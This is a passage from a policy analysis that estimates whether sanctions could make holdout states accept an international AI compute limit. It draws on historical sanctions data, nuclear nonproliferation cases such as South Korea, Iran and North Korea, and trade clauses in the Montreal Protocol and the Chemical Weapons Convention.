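### Signs that a coalition is failing

Governments rarely announce that they are giving up on sanctions. The table lists early signs that they are doing so, with a past case of each and what a forecaster could watch for under a compute limit.

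| Sign | Past case | What to watch for with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | In 1999 Congress let the president waive many sanctions that would have blocked American contracts with India and Pakistan (Hufbauer and colleagues) | Members license sales to the holdout as exceptions, and the exceptions grow |
| Rising exports to the target's neighbours or trading hubs | Turkish gold exports to the Emirates in 2012 | A country with few large data centres starts to import many chips |
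| A separate deal | Argentina's five-year grain agreement with the Soviet Union in 1980 | One supplier signs a long contract with the holdout |
| Lapsed renewals | The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expire unless all members agree to renew them every six months | A member delays a renewal vote or lets its licensing rules expire |
| Less contact between officials | In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings (SIPRI) | Members stop sharing sales records |

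A separate deal is probably the most serious, because it gives every other member a reason to leave before its competitors do. Rising exports to a neighbour are harder to interpret, since the neighbour may just be building its own data centres.

### How far to move the estimate

For a neutral target with a 30 per cent chance of yielding, the evidence supports fairly small changes. A standing organisation that the target cannot veto, with no major supplier outside it, might justify raising the estimate to 35 per cent. An informal coalition might justify lowering it to 25 per cent. If a capable outsider is willing to replace the missing chips, 20 per cent seems reasonable, close to the 22 per cent in the example based on Early's figures. These estimates are projections from other kinds of sanctions, and they apply to coercion. They do not cover denial, which would fail completely if an outsider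 replaced all the chips.

The same change in the odds would lower the figure for a friendly target from 38 to about 26 per cent, and for an adversary from 23 to about 15. The reduction is probably too large for an adversary, because states hostile to the senders often have powerful friends, and the 23 per cent already reflects some of the help they received.

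## Choosing the form and pace of the penalty

A coalition that stays together still has to choose what to withhold, how quickly to withhold it, and what to offer a holdout that gives way. The evidence on these choices is weaker than the evidence on targets because senders fit the measure to the case, so a measure's success rate partly reflects the disputes in which they chose it.

### Trade, finance or both

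Hufbauer and colleagues sorted their observations by whether the sender restricted its exports to the target, its imports from the target, or the target's access to credit, grants and aid. The last column uses the same Wilson method as the starting rate.

| Measures imposed | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, exports and imports | 25 of 62 | 40% | 29–53% |
| Finance only | 19 of 53 | 36% | 24–49% |
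| Exports, imports or both, without finance | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14–40% |
| Finance and imports | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| Finance and exports | 5 of 28 | 18% | 8–36% |

The table leaves out the 11 observations in which the sender only made a threat. Subtracting the table's rows from the overall totals implies that nine of those 11 succeeded, though historians can easily miss threats that failed.

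This pattern probably arose because senders used each combination of measures in a different kind of dispute. Compared with financial sanctions alone, financial sanctions with one kind of trade control succeeded about half as often, and those with both kinds succeeded slightly more often. The effect of added pressure would not easily explain both results.

Financial sanctions on their own were mostly cuts in aid. Their targets were weaker, less stable and friendlier with the sender than other targets, so even a small loss could matter. A state able to build frontier AI is unlikely to depend on aid, so the 36 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how it would respond. The full combination of sanctions cost its targets 4.3 per cent of GNP on average, about twice the average for all cases, so its higher success rate may reflect higher costs. In the book's nine regressions, which hold cost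 and prior relations constant, purely financial sanctions never did significantly better or worse than the rest.

A forecaster should therefore not adjust the estimate for the type of measure. A coalition should choose measures by their effect on the holdout's AI programme, where the differences between them are clearer. Trade controls on a few goods often just divert the trade, whereas a government that loses its usual lenders tends to pay more for credit and may struggle to finance imports. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, credits the sanctions on Iran with blocking payments to its central bank instead of pursuing the ships that carried its oil. A coalition could likewise block payments to brokers who resell AI chips.

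Measures against individual people or firms look less promising. Biersteker and Bergeijk report that the United Nations' targeted sanctions succeeded in fewer than one in four instances. Iacoviello describes research finding that, after the American sanctions against Russian companies in 2014, unsanctioned Russian firms ran short of credit and shrank more than the sanctioned ones. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI developer could likewise let the credit shortage fall on other borrowers.

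### Immediate or gradual pressure

Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to "slam the hammer" instead of tightening sanctions gradually. Slow pressure gives the target government time to rally its people and find new suppliers. Meanwhile, firms find ways around the rules and public support in the sender country fades. Their main evidence is that successful sanctions were shorter than failed ones.

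| Sender's goal | Average length of successes (years) | Average length of failures (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Regime change | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Impairing military potential | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Other major policy change | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| All | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Sanctions can end quickly without having begun at full force. They usually end when the target yields, while senders are slow to admit failure, so failed sanctions would last longer even if the speed of imposing them made no difference. Disputes between friendly states also ended sooner, after about four years on average, versus more than eight for the rest. The book's regressions include no measure of how quickly senders acted.

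The evidence from individual cases is mixed. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and purchases of military parts but not its oil supply. Italy stockpiled goods, redirected its exports and urged citizens to donate their gold wedding rings, and League members eventually stopped enforcing the sanctions. In 1988 the United States imposed sanctions on Panama in stages, weakened them with exemptions, and in the end removed Manuel Noriega by force.

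Both sets of sanctions were weak as well as slow, so we cannot separate the effect of speed from that of strength. The sanctions on Iraq in 1990 were fast and nearly total. That December, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott argued in the *Washington Post* that they would work, and as Pape notes, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that success would probably take one to two years. War began before that time was up, but Iraq then endured severe sanctions for more than a decade.

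Time may also help the sender. van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995), in *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, model a target that is unsure whether the sender is serious. Each year of sanctions makes the threat more believable, but it also gives the target's economy time to adjust. Some of the loss fades as workers and capital move to other uses, while the rest is lasting.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects work against each other. A government that looks only one year ahead values its policy at 7 units a year. Sanctions would cost it 24 units in the first year, of which 12 recur every year and the other 12 halve each year. At first the government sees a 25 per cent chance that the sender will impose them, so it expects to lose 6 units and holds out. After a year of sanctions it puts the chance at 40 per cent. The cost has fallen to 18, but the expected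 loss has risen to 7.2, so the government yields.

If only 4 of the 24 units were lasting, the expected loss would be 5.6 in the second year and would keep falling, and the government would never yield. In both versions, the government would have yielded at once had it been certain of the sanctions from the start. Early certainty therefore matters more than a long campaign, especially against a target that can adapt. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) similarly notes that the short-run and long-run effects of sanctions can differ dramatically.

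How the loss from chip denial changes over time depends on whether the holdout can make its own chips. MIRI expects a non-member's stock of AI chips to shrink as the chips wear out and become obsolete, so the loss to a state that cannot make its own would start small and grow, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the state has a chip industry, the loss could start large and shrink.

Existing contracts, as well as the time it takes to win allies' agreement, make it hard to act quickly. Hufbauer and colleagues warn senders not to cancel contracts except in extreme situations, because doing so angers the senders' own firms and loses those firms future business. But a coalition that honoured every existing chip order would keep supplying the holdout after the penalty had begun. A long negotiation also gives a holdout more warning and time to stockpile, so the treaty might need to limit deliveries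 while governments were still ratifying it.

### Benefits for joining and a way out of the penalty

The inequality for the target's choice assumed that the penalty ends when the holdout complies. If there is a chance *q* that it stays in place anyway, yielding saves the holdout less, and it concedes only when

(*p* − *q*)*C* > *V* + *R* − *B*.

Suppose the penalty costs the holdout 20 units, yielding means losing AI work and reputation worth 12 in total, and the holdout is 90 per cent sure that the coalition will maintain the penalty if it refuses. If it is sure the coalition will lift the penalty once it complies, yielding saves it an expected 18 units, so it yields. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that the penalty will stay even after it complies, yielding saves only 10, so it refuses. Adding a benefit for joining worth 3 units would then make it yield.

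Recent practice gives a holdout reason to doubt that complying would end the penalty. Iacoviello observes that many technology controls now look indefinite, and that few people expect the United States to lift its limits on China's access to advanced chipmaking technology whatever China does. CNAS (2019) notes that the United States failed to follow through on agreements to lift sanctions on Iran and Cuba, and urges officials to give every sanctions listing a credible path to removal. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the end of sanctions open. It could specify the evidence that inspectors need and a date by which sales would resume unless the Council found a violation, so that lifting the penalty would not require a new vote.

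Benefits matter most when the coalition cannot raise the cost any further. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend combining them with pressure when the stakes are high for both sides, and cite Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. They also warn that benefits can reward bad behaviour. A state might stay outside a compute limit to get a better offer. Offering every state the same terms, for example through a standing fund for poorer members, reduces that temptation.

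A state that receives chips as a benefit can keep them if it later leaves the agreement. Supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, which MIRI suggests, is easier to withdraw.

No sanctions dataset used here records inducements systematically, so there is no measured rate for their effect. A forecaster could reasonably add a few percentage points to the estimated chance of success if the holdout wants chips mainly for commercial use, and nothing if it sees AI as a route to military dominance.

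### Ladders of escalation

Most of the AI proposals raise their penalties in steps. Hufbauer and colleagues advise against adding pressure slowly while the target's conduct stays the same, but under the middle-powers ladder the penalty grows when the AI work becomes more dangerous. A coalition that imposed full isolation for a small violation would have no trade penalty left to deter a large one.

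The evidence counts against spending a long time on each step while the forbidden work continues. A coalition that waits to see whether sanctions have failed before taking the next step could wait for years. In the 18 cases that Pape attributes to force, sanctions had lasted 30 months on average before the outcome. A better sequence would start with complete chip denial and set a deadline of weeks or a few months for each further step. These deadlines would leave less time for diplomacy before a possible military strike.

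### How long sanctions take

Pape's figures suggest that sanctions work faster than the HSE averages imply. His five clear successes and three undecided cases took 14 months on average, and he infers that sanctions succeed fairly quickly if they succeed at all. The HSE average of 4.4 years includes long struggles such as the one over Rhodesia, whose outcome he attributes to force. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, using the second-edition data, found that more than half of the successes took two years or more. They also note that rounding made nearly a tenth of the episodes appear at least four times as long as they were.

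Even the 14 months that Pape's cases took is a long time in AI, where developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months. Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. He also assumes, based on a 2026 estimate, that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If the leaders stopped and a rival seven months behind kept its previous pace, it would catch up in seven months, half the time that Pape's cases took.

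### A timeline for one holdout

Suppose a holdout owns 10,000 H100s running at half their peak rate when the coalition cuts off all further chips. There is no smuggling, and the holdout carries on with its existing chips, which keep working. The compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Time since the cut-off | What the holdout can do |
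|---|---|
| 28 hours | Pass the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP |
| 4 months | Finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling |
| 14 months (Pape's average) | Start a four-month run worth 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the methods of the first day |
| 44 months (HSE average for other major policy changes) | Start a four-month run worth about 6 × 10^27 FLOP at the methods of the first day |

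The last two rows depend heavily on the rate of improvement. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the run at 44 months would be worth about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and if it fell fivefold each year, about 4 × 10^28. A holdout cut off from foreign research might improve more slowly, and MIRI thinks that a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Some of the chips would also fail before the end.

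The holdout could go much further if the coalition used ordinary trade sanctions but did not cut off the holdout's chip supply. By the earlier ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 megawatts, a gigawatt site would hold about a million H100s, at a cost of roughly $31 billion. If the holdout matched the fastest planned build, it would have such a site in 12 months and could then perform 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day.

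How computation translates into ability is less certain. If the length of task that AI systems could complete doubled every seven months, it would grow about 80-fold in 44 months. If it doubled every four months, the growth would be about 2,000-fold. Both rates are assumptions, and they are more realistic for a holdout that can keep adding chips.

A forecast for a compute limit therefore needs a deadline. If more than half of successful sanctions take at least two years, a neutral holdout with a 30 per cent chance of eventually yielding has a less than 15 per cent chance of yielding within two years. For an adversary that faces no threat of force, the chance falls from 10 per cent to less than 5. These figures are projected from slower disputes, and a penalty that the holdout believed in from the first day could work sooner. A coalition that needed results within months would have to rely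 mainly on the threat made beforehand and on denial. Denial would have to reach the chips the holdout already owned, which an export ban cannot do.

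## Checking the estimate against nuclear weapons sanctions

For about half a century governments have used sanctions to stop other states from building nuclear weapons. These cases are the closest match in the sanctions record to a compute limit, which would also require a state to give up a technology it may think vital to its security. The 30 per cent starting rate already draws on some of these disputes, but that average doesn't show how much the results depended on timing. Sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear programme that was under way, though the threat of them may have kept many states from starting one.

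### Miller's argument

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, accepts that American sanctions have failed to halt weapons programmes already in progress, but argues that the threat of sanctions deterred other states from starting them. In the late 1970s, after India's first nuclear test, Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states that took certain steps towards the bomb. States that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection had the most to lose and held back, so the sanctions fell on less dependent states that went ahead. This is the selection effect described earlier, and it would make the sanctions look useless even if they had prevented several nuclear arsenals.

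Both conditions are necessary because a threat to cut off aid won't deter a state that doesn't believe it and means little to a state that receives no aid. Miller adds that states close to the United States are probably also more receptive to the norms it promotes, so some of their restraint may come from persuasion.

He tests this with a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, all of which support the argument. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, extends the study, and four scholars reviewed it in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The book's models compare the years before and after 1976, when the threat became credible. Dependence on the United States significantly lowers the odds that a state pursues nuclear weapons, even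 when the model includes ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also lowers them.

In the book's count, sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 5 to 33 per cent. This is close to the success rate of 2 in 15 in the HSE data for sanctions aimed at impairing military potential without force, but the two counts overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

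Miller argues that sanctions can still work once imposed if the target had underestimated their likelihood or severity. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes when American penalties seemed unlikely, before the laws of the 1970s. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down after facing broad international sanctions that were harsher than the American ones they had expected.

New nuclear weapons programmes have also become rarer. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. The rate fell from about one every two years to fewer than one a decade. Miller also points out that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that Washington has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking the bomb since India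 and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998.

### Objections to Miller's argument

Other things changed at about the same time as American sanctions law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Two of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann and Julia Macdonald, doubt that anyone can fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the sanctions law. Miller replies that the treaty alone did not deter Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa, which all began programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also asks why supply controls would have restrained only America's friends, given that the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all took part in them. The first reply is weaker than the second, because the treaty had few years to work before 1976 and, as Miller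 concedes, may have grown more powerful as more states ratified it.

Another reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, objects that Washington often failed to apply its own rules. The Carter administration waived restrictions to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel. American officials stayed publicly silent about a suspected South African test in 1979, and they largely ignored Pakistan's nuclear programme while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Miller answers that policy hardened considerably, since before 1964 the United States had rarely threatened proliferators and had even considered helping France. Both can be right, because a threat that was usually but not always carried out could have deterred a cautious government without stopping a determined one.

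The most important objection for a forecast is about motive. Macdonald observes that Miller infers what a government believed from what it did, and he agrees that the book needed more evidence from inside those governments. From outside, a state that the threat deterred looks the same as one that never wanted the bomb. Suppose 40 states depended on the United States and none started a programme. If 4 of them would have started one without the threat, it deterred those 4, and the other 36 would have abstained anyway. Nobody knows the real number, so Miller's finding supports the claim that threats deter dependent states but doesn't show how often they do.

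Andrew Coe, the fourth reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman had argued that if the United States had let its friends build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence. In their account, the two countries therefore cooperated to stop everyone. Miller disputes their explanation of how the treaty came about, but it is hard to explain why so few states went nuclear without Soviet cooperation.

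### Six programmes

The table compares six states that pursued nuclear weapons or the means to make them. The exposure column is a rough judgement of how much the senders could take away.

| State | Main demand | Exposure | What else was involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Cancel a reprocessing plant | High | American troops and protection | Cancelled in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Stop reprocessing fuel | High | American arms and protection | Promised in 1976, stopped for good in 1988 |
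| Pakistan | End the weapons programme | Moderate | American need for its help in Afghanistan | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| Libya | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons | Low to the United States, higher to UN sanctions | Secret talks, invasion of Iraq | Gave them up in 2003 |
| Iran | Limit uranium enrichment | Low to the United States, high to the wider coalition | Sanctions relief, later air strikes | Accepted limits in 2015, broke them from 2019 |
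| North Korea | Freeze, then dismantle the programme | Low, except to China | Fuel, reactors, talks, risk of war | Froze plutonium work in 1994, tested in 2006 |

South Korea wanted to buy a French plant for reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which yields plutonium, but cancelled under pressure from the United States. Pape counts this, with reservations, as a success for sanctions. But South Korea also relied on American troops to deter an attack from the North, and Washington could cast doubt on that protection as well as on its help with civil nuclear power. The case is therefore weak evidence that economic pressure works alone. South Korea's restraint also depends on the protection lasting. The Carnegie Endowment describes how growing regional threats have revived open discussion of a South Korean bomb.

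Hufbauer and colleagues scored the Taiwan case 16, but Pape called it a failure because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing and then carried on. Miller uses it as evidence that pressure worked on a dependent ally. Much of the difference comes from when the outcome is judged. The secret work ended only in 1988, after a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington insisted that Taiwan shut down its research reactor. A forecaster would have to record a failure if judging the case after one year, but a success after twelve.

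Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats from the start but continued its nuclear work anyway, perhaps because it feared the United States would abandon it regardless or thought it could hide the work. A state with an undeclared chip cluster could reason the same way. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how Taiwan later formalized its restraint in a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, which required it to promise not to make nuclear fuel.

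**Pakistan** received American aid, so it had something to lose. Sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not persuade it to stop its weapons programme, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 the Carter and Reagan administrations offered military aid despite the programme. Miller thinks a larger inducement, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. Coe argues that Pakistan expected the benefits whether or not it stopped, so they gave it no reason to stop. The sanctions gave it no reason either, because Pakistan could see that Washington needed its help.

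Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. By then it had been under American sanctions for about two decades and had spent years under United Nations sanctions imposed over the bombing of an airliner. But the announcement also followed secret talks about ending Libya's isolation, the American invasion of Iraq nine months earlier, and the seizure that October of a shipment of parts for enriching uranium. The nuclear programme had made little progress, so Libya gave up less than Pakistan would have. Sanctions probably helped persuade Libya to negotiate, but there is no good way to separate their effect from the effects of the bargain and the fear of attack.

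**Iran** resisted American sanctions for decades. From 2010 the European Union and others joined in, and the penalties reached its oil exports and banks. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment, with inspections, in return for sanctions relief. Miller acknowledges that inducements mattered here, and the deal was a compromise that let Iran keep some enrichment. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

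In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three of them. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, a clause in the 2015 arrangements that let a participant alleging a serious breach start a 30-day clock. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning in September. A compute limit could include a similar clause, which would remove the need for consensus that hampers the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. However, snapback restores only the legal obligation. Russia and China declared that the returned sanctions had no legal force, and a state that rejects a measure is unlikely to enforce it. The bombing also makes it hard to attribute any change in Iran's conduct after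 June 2025 to sanctions.

North Korea planned early for isolation. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang 2018) recounts that the country asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a weapon in the 1960s, and both refused. It then built a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, which reduced its reliance on foreign supplies. When the United States sought UN sanctions in 1993 and 1994, China resisted because it feared that the regime would collapse and send refugees across the border.

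A bargain did more than sanctions to restrain North Korea's nuclear program. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities and admitted inspectors, and the United States promised oil, two power reactors and better relations. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, judge that the deal worked for a few years and then broke down because both sides failed to comply. The oil often came late, work on the reactors fell behind, and Washington lifted few sanctions. North Korea secretly began to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, with help from Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment, and the deal collapsed.

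After another round of talks, North Korea agreed in principle to disarm in a September 2005 statement. American financial sanctions over its illicit business deepened the mistrust, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device a year later. By the end of 2017 it had tested a thermonuclear weapon and long-range missiles. China has voted for many UN sanctions on North Korea, but Chang (2026), in a piece of policy advocacy, accuses China of helping it evade them by land and sea.

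Dependence on the United States predicts fairly well, though not perfectly, which of these states stopped their nuclear programmes. The two that relied on American protection eventually stopped, while Pakistan, Iran and North Korea did not stop for good. Libya fits least well because it had little left to lose from the United States alone. In no case did economic penalties clearly end a determined programme by themselves.

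Some states also gave in to the separate demand to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy, Japan and South Korea, all prominent holdouts, ratified it within about two years of India's nuclear test in May 1974. According to *The Smiling Buddha effect*, the test strengthened the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada, which led to policy changes that included threats. These cases are among the closest precedents for penalising a state until it signs a compute limit. But all three states were friendly with the countries pressing them to join, and Italy and Japan were giving up the option of building nuclear weapons more than an existing programme.

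### What carries over to AI

MIRI's team cites the severe sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's programme as examples of how the international community can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, though it acknowledges that AI is different in many ways. Neither state gave up its programme under that pressure alone. South Korea, Taiwan and the states that never started a programme are better precedents for a policy meant to succeed without force.

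In the cases where nuclear sanctions succeeded, the United States could withdraw much more than trade. A coalition that included it might use the same leverage over states that rely on its protection. But Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would withhold only chips, and several likely buyers of large clusters do not depend on any chip supplier for their defence. Chip denial by itself would therefore achieve less than the nuclear successes suggest. However, a state without its own chip industry may depend more on the five suppliers for computing than most states depended on the United States for trade.

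Timing may matter even more. A government with no large AI developers can accept a ceiling without closing a firm or dismissing its scientists. Once it has built the clusters, it has more to give up, and people whose careers depend on the programme will argue for keeping it. A treaty would publish its penalties in advance, removing the surprise that helped imposed sanctions work on South Korea and Taiwan. That should deter more states, but sanctions would be less likely to change the behaviour of those that defied the treaty.

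Coe and Vaynman's point about the superpowers suggests that a compute limit would also have to bind their allies. If the United States exempted its allies, China would have reason to exempt its friends, and the limit would collapse. Pakistan's case shows that a government imposing sanctions may exempt a target it comes to need for something else. US licences for some chip sales to China show that commercial interests can have the same effect.

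The record also gives governments reason to doubt promises that pressure will end if they comply. CNAS (2019) points out that heavy sanctions on Iraq continued after it had dismantled its weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq still had them. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow Gadhafi, who had disarmed eight years earlier. A government that studies these cases will assume a high *q*, the chance in the earlier inequality that the pressure continues after it yields. It may also conclude that giving up a powerful technology invites attack. That fear would grow if frontier AI became an important part of military strength.

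### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons earn no money, and South Korea could cancel its reprocessing plant and still build nuclear power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. A ceiling on training compute would restrict a commercial product that firms across the economy use. Members of a compute agreement could keep existing models and supervised computing, but the training runs it prohibited would often be the profitable ones. Governments would face lobbying from their own AI companies and those companies' customers, whereas lobbying in nuclear negotiations came mainly from exporters. The benefits offered for joining would therefore have to be larger.

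Miller's encouraging result concerns states that had not begun a nuclear weapons programme. The United States and China are well past that stage in frontier AI, so their refusal would belong in the group where sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases. A few other countries have firms that train large models, and they fall somewhere between the two groups.

The nuclear record also doesn't show what happens when the leading state refuses. The United States led the sanctions in nearly all these cases, and nobody forced it to give up its arsenal. The treaty let the five states that had tested by 1967 keep their weapons. A compute limit would bind the strongest states too, which may make it easier for others to accept. But if the leading state refused, a coalition of middle powers would have to put pressure on a state that has usually applied it. Most of the forms of dependence Miller measures would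 then favour the holdout, because many coalition members would rely on it for trade and defence.

The standard of success also differs. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann reads Miller's work as showing that there would otherwise be many more. By that measure, American policy did well. MIRI wants participation at least equal to that in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also says that a single incautious project could undo every member's restraint. On that view, the failure rate of nuclear diplomacy would be too high for an AI agreement.

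Senders also had more time to try again with nuclear programmes. North Korea took more than four decades to get from its first requests for help to its first test, and Taiwan's secret work was still unfinished twelve years after its promise. The 10,000-chip holdout in the earlier timeline would pass the proposed ceiling in 28 hours, so the limit would lose its purpose long before a sender had waited twelve years for an ally to stop.

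### How the nuclear record changes the estimates

The nuclear cases do not justify raising the earlier estimate of 10 per cent or less for an adversary that already has a programme and faces no threat of force. The best evidence for a higher estimate is the limits Iran accepted in 2015, but those required a wide coalition and a generous bargain, and for several years the pressure on Iran came with talk of military strikes.

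The estimate of 38 per cent for a friendly state with a programme looks about right if the state depends on the coalition for its security. South Korea and Taiwan eventually stopped their nuclear weapons programmes, but Pakistan, which had weaker ties and faced a sanctioning state with other priorities, did not. If the coalition can withhold only chips, a figure nearer 30 per cent is safer.

A dependent state that has not started deserves a larger adjustment. Miller, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards nuclear arsenals after China's test in 1964, and that American efforts helped to stop all but India. Three out of four is encouraging, but the Wilson range is 30 to 95 per cent, and those efforts included American protection as well as pressure. The general sanctions record gave 38 per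 cent for an undecided state, and about 50 per cent seems reasonable for one that relies on the coalition for both chips and defence. The main reason not to go higher is that this estimate applies evidence about weapons to a technology with large civilian uses, where profits are at stake.

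## Checking the estimate against treaties that restrict trade with non-members

The nuclear cases mostly concern states that had to stop a programme. The closest precedents for the separate demand to sign are treaties whose members restrict trade with any state that stays outside. The sanctions datasets mostly omit these treaties because the datasets record disputes with a named target. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains that environmental treaties commonly restrict trade with non-members unless they meet the treaty's requirements anyway.

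*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 and finds that those with more trade restrictions later gained more members. The proposed explanation is that firms in outside states lose business and press their governments to join. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention, for example, restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member states. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines then reformed their fishing practices and joined. The comparison can't show how many states would have joined anyway, because negotiators may write trade restrictions into treaties they already expect to grow.

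### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were CFCs, which were cheap, safe to handle, and used in many places, from refrigerators to electronics factories. The protocol's trade clause, *Article 4* (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting on 1 January 1990. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), by 1993 the bans also covered exports to non-members and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

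Developing countries had ten extra years before the limits applied to them, so joining would have required little of them at first. Even so, DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them to have joined by the 1990 London meeting. DeSombre's explanation is that a country that only imported CFCs had to join to be sure of its supply, but China and India had their own factories and could have supplied other outsiders too.

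In London the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Negotiators had worried about those costs from the start, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund's budget for its first three years was $160 million, and members added $80 million to cover those two countries.

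The timing suggests that money brought in the producers, but at the same meeting in London the members also tightened the trade clause, extending to industrial countries an export ban that had originally applied only to developing members. China and India may have been responding to both changes. Brack reports that the negotiators themselves disagreed afterwards about whether the bans were mainly meant to win members or to stop CFC factories from moving abroad. Beron and co-authors (2003) dispute that the trade clause made the protocol more attractive to join.

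Cheap substitutes do not explain why the early members joined. DuPont, a major American CFC producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, while the treaty was being negotiated. Competitively priced substitutes for some uses appeared in 1988, but many others cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. DeSombre argues that firms developed substitutes because the treaty guaranteed a market. By the time China and India joined, some substitutes were on sale and the Fund would help pay for them. A government that wants the most capable AI has no comparable substitute, since supervised computing under a ceiling would not provide it.

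Signing the treaty did not stop production. Developing members could increase their use of CFCs until a freeze in July 1999, and by then China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons, a related group of chemicals. China had asked the Fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. By industry estimates from the 1990s, up to a fifth of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. Developing countries later phased out CFCs, but in 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the emissions by measuring the atmosphere, which would not reveal a hidden training run.

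The protocol also asked members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Members dropped the idea in 1993 because, according to the OECD, detecting the traces would have been very expensive in some cases and impossible in others. The import bans in the AI proposals have the same weakness, because members could refuse to buy a non-member's AI service but could not easily tell whether an imported drug or piece of software came from an unsupervised model.

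### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and open their chemical industries to inspection. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-members. Since April 2000 they also may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses, with non-members. They may sell the widely used Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members that certify how they will use them.

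The trade clause gave American chemical firms a reason to lobby for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade association estimated that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. But the United States had helped to write the treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so the clause needed to change at most a few senators' votes.

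Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 states in April 1997 to about 140 within four years, and to 193 by 2025. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has neither inspectors nor a trade ban aimed at non-members, took more than twenty years to reach 140. The trade clause may explain part of the difference. However, the chemical treaty also opened for signature after the Cold War, when governments were more willing to join such agreements, and it had a permanent organisation to recruit them.

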